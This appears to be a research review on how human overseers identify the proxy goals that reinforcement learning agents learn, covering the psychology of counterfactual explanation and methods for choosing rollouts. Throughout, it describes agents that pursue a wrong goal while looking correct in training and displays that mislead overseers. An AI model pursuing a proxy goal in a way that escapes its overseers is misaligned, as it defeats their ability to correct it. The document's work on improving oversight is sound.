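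The students explored in very different ways. One wrote 41 usable rules, mostly checking whether a few values stayed within their limits. Another wrote only 13, but they covered 10 of the researchers' 15 types. One student wrote that the enemy wins if the agent's base in the top lane is destroyed, then wrote seven more rules with almost the same structure. People listing foods similarly tend to name related ones in succession. Lam and colleagues suggest that software could generate such variations, leaving people more time to think of different kinds of rules.

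The method partly avoids the trap in Wason's task, because the user only states an expectation and the program looks for counterexamples in all the recorded predictions. But it can't check an expectation that nobody thinks of stating. Only 22 of the usable rules, those about symmetry, involved altered situations, and the program created these itself by swapping the lanes or the players. (One student wanted to swap both at once, which the program did not support.)

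The study also contains little about finding a proxy. The rules test whether the agent's predictions make sense, including its estimates of who will win, but not what the agent is pursuing. An agent that understood the game perfectly could follow every rule and still have the wrong goal.

### Imagining a rollout without running it

Even a well-chosen alternative may teach people little if they only imagine it. In *Learning to Plan from Actual and Counterfactual Experiences*, Yang and Gerstenberg had people guide a figure across a small grid where some tiles were unsafe. An unsafe tile turned into quicksand on 80% of trials, and people found out only when the figure stepped on it. After each trial, one group looked back at what had happened and planned a better route, but did not find out what would have happened on that route.

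In the first study, with 60 participants, those who imagined better routes did no better on later trials than those who only gained experience or those who planned routes for a new day. In the second study, 98 participants also had to mark every tile in the grid as safe or unsafe at the end. The estimated effect of imagining better routes was 0.24 more correct tiles out of 24, with a 95% interval from −1.01 to 1.48. The participants had taken the exercise seriously, since their imagined routes contained fewer unsafe tiles than their actual ones.

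Yang and Gerstenberg offer several possible reasons. Imagining routes may have taken more effort than it was worth, or people in the other group may have imagined alternatives without being told to. The task may also have been too simple for imagining routes to help, because people could improve just by avoiding tiles where they had met quicksand. According to Byrne, imagining better outcomes has helped in other settings, for example with later attempts at anagrams.

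These participants were learning about a grid from their own choices, whereas an overseer is learning about an agent. But the lack of feedback is a problem in both cases, because an overseer imagines a rollout from what they already believe. Someone who thinks the CoinRun agent seeks the wall will imagine it stopping at a passable wall, and only running the policy will show that it doesn't.

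## Which counterfactuals people find explanatory, and when these mislead

An overseer who runs a policy in an altered level sees what the agent does there but still has to work out why, and people find some comparisons much more explanatory than others. Psychologists have built fairly precise models of how people pick out one cause of an event. They have also found that looking for an explanation can make people worse at learning exceptions, and those exceptions may be the evidence an overseer needs most.

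### How people pick one cause among many

A forest fire needs both a spark and oxygen, yet people say that lightning caused it and rarely mention the oxygen. In *Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection*, Quillien and Lucas explain such judgments as a two-step process. People first imagine other ways the event could have gone, favoring alternatives that are likely and close to what happened. They then call a factor the cause if it correlates strongly with the outcome across these alternatives. Oxygen correlates only weakly with fire because many of the imagined forests contain oxygen and don't burn.

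For the first step, Quillien and Lucas borrow a formula from earlier work on counterfactual reasoning. The probability that a person imagines factor $X$ having the value $x$ is

$$SP(X=x)=s\,\delta(x)+(1-s)\Pr(x).$$

Here $\Pr(x)$ is how likely the value $x$ is in general, and $\delta(x)$ is 1 if $X$ really had that value and 0 otherwise. The number $s$ is the probability that a person copies any given fact from the real event. Otherwise, they draw the value at random according to how likely each value is in general. The rules of the situation then determine the outcome. A value of $s=0.73$ fitted the experiments best.

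Suppose Alice draws one ball from each of two boxes and wins if both balls are colored. The first box contains one green ball and nine black ones, and the second contains four blue and six black. Alice draws green and blue, and wins. According to the formula, people imagine her drawing green in $0.73+0.27\times0.1=75.7\%$ of the alternatives, and blue in 83.8%. Across these alternatives, drawing green correlates with winning at about 0.75, and drawing blue at about 0.58. If the formula is right, people will therefore say that the green ball did more to cause the win.

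The clearest test comes from two experiments that used the same game with different draws. A player draws one ball from each of three urns, which hold 20 balls each, and wins if at least two of the drawn balls are colored. One group of participants saw a player draw three colored balls. Another group saw a player draw a black ball from the urn with the most colored balls and win with the other two. Both groups rated, from 1 to 9, how far they agreed that the player won because of each colored ball. The table compares their average ratings with the correlations that the formula gives for $s=0.73$. The averages include only the 191 and 197 people who answered questions about the probabilities correctly.

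| Colored balls in the urn | Three colored balls: correlation | Three colored balls: rating | Two colored balls: correlation | Two colored balls: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 0.33 | 5.52 | 0.66 | 7.65 |
| 10 of 20 | 0.46 | 6.52 | 0.47 | 6.36 |
| 19 of 20 | 0.19 | 5.12 | (black ball) | (black ball) |

When the player drew three colored balls, people gave the most credit to the middle urn. In many nearby alternatives, the player misses the rare ball and gets the common one, so winning depends on the middle urn. When the player drew a black ball from the last urn, both other balls were needed, so winning depended mostly on the rare one. People's ranking of the first two urns reversed although the odds were the same, so they must have imagined alternatives close to what they saw. A version of the model with $s=0$, in which people ignore what happened, predicted the ratings poorly.

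In another of their experiments, 357 people watched clips of a game like pinball. A flipper at the top sent a ball to one side, where a second flipper guided it into a winning bucket. People agreed more strongly that the top flipper's direction caused the win if the flipper on the other side, which the ball never reached, pointed away from its bucket (7.11, against 4.95 otherwise). An overseer's explanation of a rollout may likewise depend on what they think would have happened if the agent had taken another route, which a video doesn't show.

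In a competing theory, people separately weigh whether a cause was necessary and whether it was sufficient. This theory predicted average ratings better than the model did in a third set of judgments about urns (a correlation of 0.98 against 0.80), but did worse in the experiments described here.

These participants also differed greatly from an overseer, who doesn't know the rule the agent follows. They knew all the rules of the game and only had to decide which of the known causes to emphasize. The model therefore describes how someone who already has a view of the agent would explain a rollout, and their explanation could fit the model perfectly even if that view were wrong.

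### Taking the cause away

*Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) sets out a related theory, the counterfactual simulation model. For example, ball A hits ball B, which then rolls through a gate. To decide whether A caused this, people mentally remove A, keep everything else the same, and simulate where B would have gone. They are unsure of its exact path, so the model adds random variation. If B misses the gate in three of four simulations, the model gives a 75% probability that A was the cause.

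In an experiment with 18 such clips, one group judged whether B would have missed the gate without A, and another judged whether A caused B to go through. The two groups' average answers had a correlation of 0.96. Eye tracking suggests that people simulate the path B would have taken without A, even when they aren't told to. When they had to judge the cause, about a quarter of their rapid eye movements before the collision landed near that path, compared with 8% when they only had to judge where B went.

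The two theories differ in which alternatives matter. Gerstenberg's model removes the candidate cause and holds the other circumstances fixed. In Quillien and Lucas's theory, people also imagine those circumstances varying, so a cause scores highly only if it would also have mattered in somewhat different situations. Gerstenberg's model also covers cases where it is unclear what would have happened without the cause, and Quillien and Lucas consider its scope slightly different from that of their own theory.

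In Gerstenberg's model, people apply a second test when there are several candidate causes. Besides imagining what would have happened without a ball, they consider whether a small change to it would have altered exactly how the outcome came about. In a chain where A hits B and B hits a third ball, people give B some responsibility even though the third ball would have gone through the gate without it. An overseer could confuse these two kinds of influence. For example, a coin might slightly alter how an agent moves without affecting where it ends up.

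When a scene contains agents, it is harder to know what to remove. In another of Gerstenberg's experiments, a blue figure pulls a block aside, and a red figure reaches a star in time. One could ask what would have happened if the blue figure had been absent, had wanted something else, or had been replaced by someone else. Gerstenberg leaves open which comparison matters most to people. Their judgments also depended on both the blue figure's effect and its apparent intention. When the blue figure wanted to hinder the red one, people held it responsible for the red one's failure, even if the red one would have failed anyway. If overseers do this too, someone who believes that an agent wants the coin may overestimate how much the coin affects where the agent goes. Running the policy in the same level without the coin would show whether the coin has any effect.

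### "Why this rather than that?"

According to a well-known story, the bank robber Willie Sutton was asked why he robbed banks and answered that he did it because that was where the money was. He had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the person asking wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than earning an honest living. An explanation of why one thing happened rather than another is called a contrastive explanation.

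The question "Why did the agent run to the end of the level?" is ambiguous in the same way. If the contrast is getting stuck at the first obstacle, the answer is that the agent learned to jump. If the contrast is another agent that went for the coin, the answer may be that the other agent had trained with coins in random places. Only the third contrast, with this same agent going to the coin, is about what the agent pursues. All three answers can be true, but an overseer who accepts either of the first two has not diagnosed the agent.

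Choosing a contrast makes a question easier to answer but narrows the search. Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2020), in *The surprising consequences of engaging in contrastive explanation*, give the example of someone who wonders why Alex, rather than somebody else, ate the cake. That person will look for differences between people and pay little attention to differences between foods. In their study, 340 adults tried to discover imperfect patterns that predicted an outcome, and the best predictions required patterns along more than one dimension. Committing to a single contrast made people worse at discovering the other patterns.

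A contrastive pair of rollouts might have a similar effect. If two rollouts differ only in the coin's position, an overseer may ask why the agent took the coin in one and not in the other, and answer by pointing to the coin's position. The overseer might then not notice that the agent took the same route both times. Vasilyeva and Lombrozo did not test pairs of videos or judgments about machines, so this is only a plausible extension. If it holds, overseers should see pairs that vary different features, and should also look for what stayed the same within each pair.

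### When explaining hides exceptions

Explaining can itself cause errors. In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder had 240 people learn to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two categories. Each vehicle had its own color, so people could succeed by memorizing the colors. The categories also followed a broader pattern, with vehicles in one suited to cold climates and those in the other to warm ones. This pattern always held for half of the participants, but for the rest, two of the ten vehicles broke it.

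After each guess, people learned the right category and studied the vehicle for seven seconds. Some had to explain aloud why it might belong there, and others said what they were thinking. They went through the ten vehicles up to 15 times, stopping once they sorted all of them correctly. When the pattern had exceptions, 52% of those who explained never sorted all ten correctly, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. When the pattern always held, explaining didn't harm learning and may have sped it up slightly.

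The reason seems to be that people who explain look for broad patterns at the expense of individual cases. Those who had explained were better at classifying features that belonged to the climate pattern and worse at classifying colors. When describing how the categories differed, they were also more likely to mention the pattern and less likely to mention color.

In a second experiment, 164 people learned which of ten individuals often gave to charity. Age and personality predicted this either perfectly or with exceptions. Half the participants explained each individual's behavior while learning, and the others expected to explain it later. As in the first experiment, explaining increased errors only when there were exceptions, here by about half a standard deviation. This task is closer to an overseer's because it concerns behavior, but participants still learned to predict a fixed fact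 about each individual rather than infer a goal.

If an agent follows one broad rule, asking overseers to explain each rollout may help them find that rule. But the cheese-seeking mouse pursued different goals in different mazes, and an overseer trying to explain its behavior as corner-seeking might dismiss the runs in which it went for the cheese. An exception can also be the only sign that a guess is wrong. It would probably be safer to ask overseers to list the rollouts their explanation doesn't fit before they settle on it.

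People also tend to prefer explanations with few causes. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) told students about an alien with two symptoms. One disease would cause both symptoms, and two other diseases would each cause a different one. When asked for the most satisfying explanation, 96% of the students chose the single disease. This choice is sensible if all three diseases are about equally rare, because an alien is then less likely to have two diseases than one.

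However, the preference for the simpler explanation persisted even when that explanation was less likely. In later experiments, Lombrozo gave people evidence about how common the diseases were. They needed disproportionately strong evidence before they favored two diseases over one, though they did favor two when that was unmistakably more likely. People who chose the one-disease explanation when it was unlikely also overestimated how common that disease was.

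Further research suggests that people don't always prefer simpler explanations. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports a study of 544 adults in which the preference for one cause over two was strongest when there were two independent effects to explain. The preference was modest when either one cause or two could produce a single effect, and it reversed under a third arrangement of causes. According to Neuroscience News, the psychologist Thalia Vrantsidis attributes the preference partly to people overlooking causes that an explanation doesn't mention.

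An overseer often has two effects to explain. For example, a mouse might ignore the cheese in one maze and get stuck in another. A single wrong goal might account for both, or the mouse might have a wrong goal and also be unable to get through certain passages. The experiments on aliens suggest that people would lean toward the single fault unless they had strong evidence for two, so an overseer should test the mouse's skill separately. A simple explanation can still be right. "Move right" involves only one cause, and it predicted what the CoinRun agent would do at the passable wall.

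### Should overseers see the counterfactuals they would imagine anyway?

Designers of explanations for AI systems might try to work with these tendencies. Byrne (2019), in *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, points out that some counterfactuals help people understand an AI system more than others, and argues that psychological findings about the counterfactuals people create should guide the choice. Applied to overseers, this idea leads to the following argument:

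1. People understand why something happened by comparing it with alternatives.
2. Some alternatives come to mind more readily than others, in ways that psychologists can partly predict.
3. People understand an explanation better if it uses alternatives that come to mind readily.
4. An overseer who understands an explanation better is more likely to name the proxy correctly.
5. Overseers should therefore see the counterfactuals they would naturally imagine.

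The experiments with billiard balls and urns support the idea that people compare events with alternatives, and several decades of research show that some alternatives come to mind first. Familiar alternatives are plausibly easier to follow, but there is little evidence that they help people understand agents. Gajcin and Dusparic's reachable states are fairly close to natural alternatives, since the agent would probably reach them itself, but they were no better than generated pictures at showing people what the agents preferred.

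The step from understanding an explanation to naming the proxy is the weakest. With the Ms. Pacman agents, how well people thought they understood an explanation was a poor guide to whether they named the right goal. Even an explanation that is easy to follow doesn't help people choose between two candidate goals if both predict everything it shows.

Natural counterfactuals will often have this defect. People imagine what is likely, and an overseer's idea of what is likely comes largely from training levels, where the proxy and the intended goal lead to the same behavior. The formula from Quillien and Lucas gives a rough idea of how serious this could be, although nobody has tested it on overseers. Assume that $s=0.73$ and that an overseer expects the coin to be at the end of 95% of levels and the end wall to be solid in 99%.

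After watching an ordinary level, the overseer would imagine the coin somewhere else in only $0.27\times0.05=1.35\%$ of alternatives. In the rest, the coin would be in its usual place, where the overseer can't tell coin-seeking from moving right.

The odds improve once the overseer has watched the agent run past a coin in the middle of a level. The displaced coin is then part of what happened, so it would remain off the end in about 74% of the imagined alternatives. But the overseer has already seen how the agent behaves with a displaced coin, and now needs to distinguish "move right" from "go to the wall". A passable wall would appear in $0.27\times0.01=0.27\%$ of alternatives. Only about one in 500 would have both a displaced coin and a passable wall, the combination that separates all three goals.

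These calculations give very different results for likely alternatives and close ones. Moving the coin leaves an ordinary level's enemies, obstacles and walls unchanged, so the result is close to what the overseer has seen. It is also very unlikely, which is why it can separate the goals. The same is true of making the wall passable after the coin has moved. Close alternatives help an overseer because they make the cause of any change in behavior easier to find, whereas likely ones mostly repeat the conditions of training.

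The urn experiments and the CoinRun results seem to imply that overseers should see rollouts that are close to something they have already watched but that they would not have expected. No study has compared such rollouts with the ones people would imagine themselves. One exception is changing the contrast of the image, which is also a single, unexpected change but only made the CoinRun agent incompetent.

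### Eight rollouts with a lazy coin-seeker

Even rollouts with the coin in unusual places can suggest a convincing but wrong explanation. In an invented example, an overseer watches a CoinRun agent in eight levels. In four, the coin is easy to reach, close to the direct route to the right. In the other four, it is on a high ledge that requires a detour. The agent takes three of the easy coins, jumps over the fourth, and takes none of the coins on ledges.

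If overseers treat the rollouts they have watched like the alternatives people imagine, they will look for whatever correlates with taking the coin. For two yes-or-no factors, the correlation is

$$r=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ count the easy coins the agent took and missed, and $c$ and $d$ count the coins on ledges it took and missed. This gives

$$r=\frac{3\cdot4-1\cdot0}{\sqrt{4\cdot4\cdot3\cdot5}}\approx0.77.$$

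The strong correlation suggests that the agent seeks coins but won't go far for them. This is a single, sensible cause that explains seven of the eight rollouts. People tend to neglect exceptions like the remaining one when they are explaining something.

The coin was present in all eight levels, so these rollouts can't show whether it affected the agent's route. The overseer can find out by running the policy in the same levels without the coin. According to Gerstenberg's model, people make this same change in their heads, but here the policy determines the result.

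| Levels | Coin's position | With the coin | Without the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Easy to reach | The agent runs into the coin | The agent passes through the same spot |
| 4 | Easy to reach | The agent jumps over the coin | The agent jumps over the same spot |
| 5 to 8 | High ledge | The agent runs past below | The agent runs past below |

The agent follows the same route with and without the coin, except that touching a coin ends the level. It passes through the coin's spot in three of eight levels either way, so across all sixteen runs the correlation between the coin's presence and passing through that spot is 0. The agent takes a coin only when the coin lies on a route it would have followed anyway. Langosco and colleagues used the same reasoning when they counted how often their agent would hit an invisible coin.

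The second set of rollouts is useful because the first eight barely distinguish a lazy coin-seeker from an agent that only moves right. Suppose the lazy coin-seeker takes 90% of easy coins and never climbs to a ledge, while the right-mover happens to pass through an easy coin's position half the time. The chance of the observed pattern in the first eight rollouts is then $0.9^3\times0.1\approx0.073$ for the lazy coin-seeker and $0.5^4\approx0.063$ for the right-mover. An overseer who began with even odds would now give the lazy coin-seeker a probability of only 54%.

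If random events stay the same, a right-mover should repeat its route every time the coin is removed. If a lazy coin-seeker with no coin to seek falls back on running right, it will pass through the coin's old spot half of the time, whether or not it took the coin before. It therefore has only a one in 16 chance of matching its earlier runs on all four levels with easy coins. After seeing all four match, the overseer should give the lazy coin-seeker a probability of about 7%.

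A coin-seeking agent that never changed its route would also produce these results, but it would behave just like an agent that ignores coins, so calling it a coin-seeker would not improve our predictions. If the agent had taken a different route without the coin, this would not have proved that it was seeking coins. Every training level had a coin, so removing it might have disrupted the agent's behavior whatever its goal.

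Even after all sixteen runs, the overseer would not be able to tell whether the agent's goal was "move right" or "go to the wall". To find out, the overseer would have to make the end wall passable in one of the levels without a coin.

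## Choosing rollouts by coverage, importance or size of difference

An overseer with two or three candidate goals in mind can work out which level would distinguish them. But a simulator can produce thousands of rollouts of a single policy, and the overseer may not have thought of the true proxy. Researchers have therefore written rules that a program can use to choose which rollouts people see. Some rules select moments where the agent's choice of action matters most, some spread the rollouts over unfamiliar states, and some select rollouts where two policies differ greatly. None of these rules needs a list of candidate goals. This helps when the list is wrong, but the program may choose rollouts that fit every candidate equally well.

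### Moments where the choice of action matters

A car on an empty highway can drift a little to either side without consequence, but when the car in front brakes hard, it has to slow down at once. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a moment like the sudden braking a critical state, and suggest two ways of finding such states. One is to look for states where the policy strongly prefers a few actions, so that the entropy of its choice is below some threshold $t$:

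$$H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)<t.$$

The other uses the agent's action values. $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's estimate of the total reward that will follow if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. A state is critical if the best action is much better than the average one:

$$\max_a Q(s,a)-\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_a Q(s,a)>t.$$

HIGHLIGHTS, a method that Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018, compares the best action with the worst:

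$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a).$$

*From Actions to Words* (2025) describes the method as keeping a short list of states while the agent plays. A new state replaces the least important one on the list if its $I(s)$ is higher. Viewers see each chosen state in a short clip that includes the steps around it. The most important states are often nearly identical, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one on the list and replaces that one if the new state is more important.

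These formulas can rank states differently. Suppose an agent has three actions worth 10, 9.9 and 0 in one state, and 10, 5 and 5 in another. The gap between best and worst is 10 in the first state and 5 in the second, so HIGHLIGHTS ranks the first higher, where two actions are good and one is much worse. The gap between best and average is nearly the same in both, about 3.4 in the first and 3.3 in the second. Some later studies use the gap between best and second-best, which is 0.1 in the first state and 5 in the second, so the second ranks higher.

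Rollouts that show an agent avoiding disaster often don't help overseers diagnose which goal it learned. A CoinRun agent that falls into a pit can't reach the coin, the wall or anything further right, so an agent pursuing any of these three goals would jump. HIGHLIGHTS would probably select mostly such jumps. It would also tend to leave out moments when the agent runs past a coin, because an agent that ignores coins predicts no loss from missing one.

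The rule works better when the agent values something visible. In a Pacman example from *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the most important states were right next to the food when the task was to eat, and fairly close to the ghost when the task was to hunt. But the values are the agent's own estimates, and in CoinRun those estimates assigned value to the wall while the policy simply moved right.

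People seem to be bad at noticing what a set of clips leaves out, such as the agent reacting to a coin. Huang and colleagues showed 72 people sets of critical states from the game Pong, some with a deliberate error. People trusted the policy significantly less when a set showed the paddle moving the wrong way, but their ratings did not fall significantly when a set lacked an important type of state or included an unimportant one.

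In a second study, 60 people judged two driving policies that crashed about equally often, once per 700 and once per 640 time steps, although the second failed in some simple traffic situations. One group saw ten critical states per policy, one saw a minute of ordinary driving, and one saw random states. Only the people who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy (p = 0.001). This shows some skill at recognizing an unreliable agent, but participants did not have to identify the agent's goal.

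Huang and colleagues leave open whether to trust a policy that performs very well in training but treats the wrong states as critical, though they suspect it will fail in unfamiliar states. An agent that has learned a proxy could have such a policy, but it could also treat all the right states as critical for the wrong reason.

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested whether such clips reveal what an agent values. They trained agents with different rewards, then asked people which of two rewards each agent prioritized, or whether it was indifferent. Some people saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, and others saw clips around randomly chosen states, which mostly show what the agent does often. Other groups saw still images with charts of expected rewards. In Pacman (159 people across all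 groups), people did significantly better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips (p = 0.002). In a highway game (127 people), the difference was not significant, perhaps because cars on a highway can't behave in many different ways. The charts helped more than the choice of clips.

### States the agent seldom reaches

HIGHLIGHTS and critical states usually select from what the agent already does in training. Frost, Watkins and colleagues, in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, instead take the agent somewhere new:

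1. Run the policy in the training environment and pause it at a random moment.
2. Let a separate exploration policy control the agent for a fixed number of steps, so that it ends up in a state that is unusual in training.
3. Return control to the original policy and record what it does.
4. Show people the recordings.

Ideally, the new starting states would match those the agent will encounter in deployment. Nobody knows these beforehand, so Frost and colleagues aim for an even spread over all reachable states, though a user who knows more about deployment could favor some of them. The agent reaches each state by ordinary moves, which guarantees that the state is possible.

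They tested this in a grid with four connected rooms. The grid was simple enough that they could program the exploration policy by hand, so the study tests whether varied states help people, not whether a program can find such states in a harder environment. The agent had learned to reach a goal from the top-left room and usually failed from the room used in the test. Each participant watched ten rollouts. One group saw random rollouts from the top-left room, and another saw rollouts from that room containing the agent's lowest-entropy states. The third group saw rollouts from the counterfactual starting states and was the only one to see the agent in the test room.

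In each of the first task's ten questions, people saw the agent in the test room and chose which of three videos showed what it did next. The other two videos showed a policy that always succeeded and one that failed in a visibly different way. In the second task, other participants predicted whether an agent would succeed from various starting points.

| Rollouts shown | Picked the true continuation | Predicted success or failure correctly |
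|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.0% (n=10) | 63.2% (n=19) |
| Critical states | 14.6% (n=10) | 64.1% (n=17) |
| Counterfactual states | 36.4% (n=10) | 69.0% (n=21) |

In the first task, the group with counterfactual states did significantly better than the others, but hardly better than the 33.3% expected from guessing. With only ten people per group, the exact percentages are unreliable. The groups did not differ significantly in the second task. That task used two agents, each of which could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms equally, someone who always answered "fail" would have been correct about 75% of the time, more often than any group.

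### Why a score below chance is worse than a low score

Someone who learned nothing from the rollouts would guess and be right about a third of the time. To score 4%, people must hold a false belief that leads them to consistently reject the right answer.

A rough calculation shows how common such beliefs must have been. Suppose a share $k$ of the answers came from correct knowledge, a share $m$ came from a false belief that always led to a wrong video, and the rest were guesses. Then

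$$\text{accuracy}=k+\frac{1-k-m}{3},\qquad\text{so}\qquad m=1+2k-3\cdot\text{accuracy}.$$

Even if nobody knew the right answer ($k=0$), the false belief would have to account for 88% of the answers after random rollouts and 56% after critical states. The 36.4% accuracy after counterfactual states is harder to interpret, because it could come from people who nearly all guessed or from a group in which 30% of the answers came from knowledge, 51% from a false belief and 19% from guessing. If a study reports only the average, readers can't tell whether a display was uninformative or informed some people and misled others.

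The random rollouts accurately showed the agent succeeding from the top-left room, but an agent that succeeded everywhere would also succeed there, so people could not use the rollouts to tell the two apart. Frost and colleagues write that the random and critical rollouts seem to have "actively misled" people, and they noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. These participants probably chose the video of the successful policy. Rollouts from CoinRun's training levels could mislead an overseer in the same way.

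Something similar may have happened in the Pacman study by Septon and colleagues. One agent valued blue ghosts slightly more than normal pills. With clips around random states, only 12% of people recognized this (95% interval from 0 to 23%), while guessing among the three possible answers would give 33%. The maze is full of pills, so even an agent that hunts ghosts spends much of its time eating pills, and clips of its usual behavior suggest that it values pills most. HIGHLIGHTS raised the figure to 30%, still no better than guessing, so its clips seem to have removed the false impression without showing people what the agent preferred.

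Spreading the starting states therefore appears to protect people from one common mistake, at least in a small study. But it could not have moved the coin in CoinRun, because it only searches reachable states. Frost and colleagues expect their method to be of little use when the agent starts in a state that was unreachable in training, or when the rules of the environment change everywhere. They think it may still work when a piece of wall is removed, as long as this hardly affects how the agent represents its surroundings.

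The study also doesn't show whether people can identify a wrong goal. Its agent failed in an unfamiliar room, but that may have been due to incompetence rather than a wrong goal. People could have reached the strictest of the four levels of success for that room just by predicting the agent's behavior correctly, without knowing the reason for it.

### Where two policies disagree

An agent's behavior can be easier to judge next to that of another agent in the same situation. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, define a disagreement state as one in which two policies choose different actions:

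$$\pi_1(s)\neq\pi_2(s).$$

Their program runs one policy, the leader, and at every step checks what the other policy would do. When the two differ, the program runs the other policy for a few steps, records where it goes, then returns it to the point of disagreement. Afterwards the policies swap roles, because the leader determines which parts of the environment the program reaches.

Most disagreements are trivial, such as overtaking a car on the left or the right. To rank them, Amitai and Amir compare the states $s_1$ and $s_2$ that the two policies reach after a fixed number of steps. They rescale each agent's values to run from 0 to 1 and add them up:

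$$\text{importance}=\big|\,[V_1(s_1)+V_2(s_1)]-[V_1(s_2)+V_2(s_2)]\,\big|.$$

The score is high when both agents value one final state highly and the other poorly. This makes sense for finding the more skillful of two agents, but it can hide a difference in goals. Suppose one agent ends up at the coin and another at the far right, and each values its own final state at 1 and the other's at 0. The two agents' values add up to 1 for each state, so the importance is 0, and the program would rank this disagreement last. An overseer looking for a proxy would do better to rank disagreements by how much each agent prefers its own outcome, for instance by adding $V_1(s_1)-V_1(s_2)$ and $V_2(s_2)-V_2(s_1)$. That sum would be 2 in this example, the maximum.

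The comparisons did help people judge skill. In a study with 74 participants, agents played Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. Participants who saw disagreements between two agents picked the better one significantly more often than those who saw separate HIGHLIGHTS videos, for all three pairs of agents. Several viewers of the HIGHLIGHTS videos thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed its frog hopping back and forth between logs.

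A second study asked 45 people which of two highway agents showed a given trait more strongly, which is closer to identifying a goal. Disagreement clips helped significantly with one of the two pairs of agents, but largely because of a coincidence in the HIGHLIGHTS clips. One agent had learned to keep its distance from other cars, but its HIGHLIGHTS clips all happened to show it in the bottom lane, where the other agent was rewarded for driving. Some disagreement clips were also misleading. They showed an agent rewarded for keeping clear of the car ahead in an empty lane, so it drove fast and looked less careful than it was. With five clips per summary, an incidental feature can easily appear in all of them, and viewers may take it for the agent's aim.

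To use disagreements for diagnosis, an overseer needs a second policy with a known goal, such as a CoinRun agent trained with coins in random places. The overseer also needs levels where the two policies' goals conflict, because in ordinary levels the policies would mostly differ in details such as when to jump.

### Where the scores differ most

When someone tries to correct an agent, the new version may be better, or it may be worse in ways that person hasn't seen. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studies this problem with agents that moved around a grid with colored balls and lava. A blue ball was worth 4 points, a green one 2, a red one −2, stepping into lava −3, and each step −0.1. Participants knew these values. In each of five rounds, they watched the agent, marked the actions they disagreed with, and received an updated agent. The program chose each update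 from a small set of existing policies trained with different preferences, picking the one that best agreed with the corrections.

The participants then had to decide whether to keep the old agent or accept the new one. What they saw before deciding differed between four groups, with 280 people in all:

- a notice that the agent had been updated, with no choice;
- both agents on the familiar board, where the person had given the corrections;
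- both agents on a random board;
- both agents on the board $b$ where their scores $J$ differed most, that is, where $|J(\pi_{\text{new}};b)-J(\pi_{\text{old}};b)|$ was largest.

Solomon and colleagues judged each decision both by the agents' average score on 18 boards and by their scores on the familiar board alone. People who saw the largest difference chose the agent with the higher average score significantly more often than any other group. Their advantage was greatest when the update had made the agent worse. In those cases, they chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the familiar board (p = 0.0002).

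The 42.0% is below the 50% expected from guessing, though the researchers did not test whether it was reliably lower. It may be lower because people who see a real improvement on the familiar board and assume that it holds elsewhere will sometimes accept a harmful update. In the group without a choice, updates improved the agent on the familiar board in 74% of cases but improved its average score in only 65%. People who saw the familiar board were better at judging an update's effect on that board. When the update had improved the agent, 89.8% of them judged this effect correctly, compared with 77.7% of those who saw the largest difference.

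Satisfaction ratings did not track accuracy. They averaged 4.98 out of 7 for the familiar board, 4.90 for the largest difference and 4.61 for a random board, and did not differ significantly. But people rated the familiar board higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent (5.06 against 4.55, p = 0.042). An overseer who can choose between displays might therefore prefer one that hides the damage.

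### Large gaps and regret

Solomon and colleagues compare an agent with its earlier version. If the comparison is with the best possible policy instead, the difference in scores is called regret. For a policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, with intended goal $R$,

$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use regret to choose training levels. While the agent learns, a second program, the adversary, looks for levels where the agent's regret is high and gives it more of them. In the ideal version, the agent minimizes its regret under the worst mixture of levels $\Lambda$ that the adversary could choose:

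$$\min_\pi\max_\Lambda G^R(\pi;\Lambda).$$

They prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value of this objective is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward in any mixture of levels from the same set. Ordinary training has no such guarantee. If total reward per level ranges from 0 to 1 and only a share $\alpha$ of the training levels distinguishes the proxy from the intended goal, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most $\alpha$ in average reward. A training method that stops within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum may therefore produce such an agent whenever $\alpha\le\varepsilon$.

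The adversary doesn't have to be given the proxy goal. If an agent in a maze heads for the corner and ignores the cheese, its regret is high on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps choosing those levels. In one maze environment, ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to be distinguishing, while all the regret-based methods worked with 1%. A method that also edited levels could work even when the original training levels included no distinguishing ones, as long as its edits could create them.

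An overseer could search for high-regret levels in the same way and would probably find failures quickly. But high regret does not reveal why the agent failed, which the overseer has to explain even though the training algorithm can use the level without an explanation. Suppose a CoinRun level has a coin worth 10 on a ledge halfway through. An agent that moves right, an agent that seeks the wall and a coin-seeker that can't jump onto the ledge all have a regret of 10. Making the end wall passable leaves the regret at 10, so ranking levels by regret would not favor this change, although it separates the right-mover from the wall-seeker and increases the expected information gain.

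Estimating regret also requires knowing how well an agent could have done. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated this from the agent's highest score so far in each level, the method with edits did worse than ordinary training in a game with keys and chests. Chests were rare in the distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom got a high score there by luck, and the estimate of its regret was probably too low. The researchers also assume that the reward is reliable in unusual levels. An overseer who assumes this too could overlook harm that the reward does not measure.

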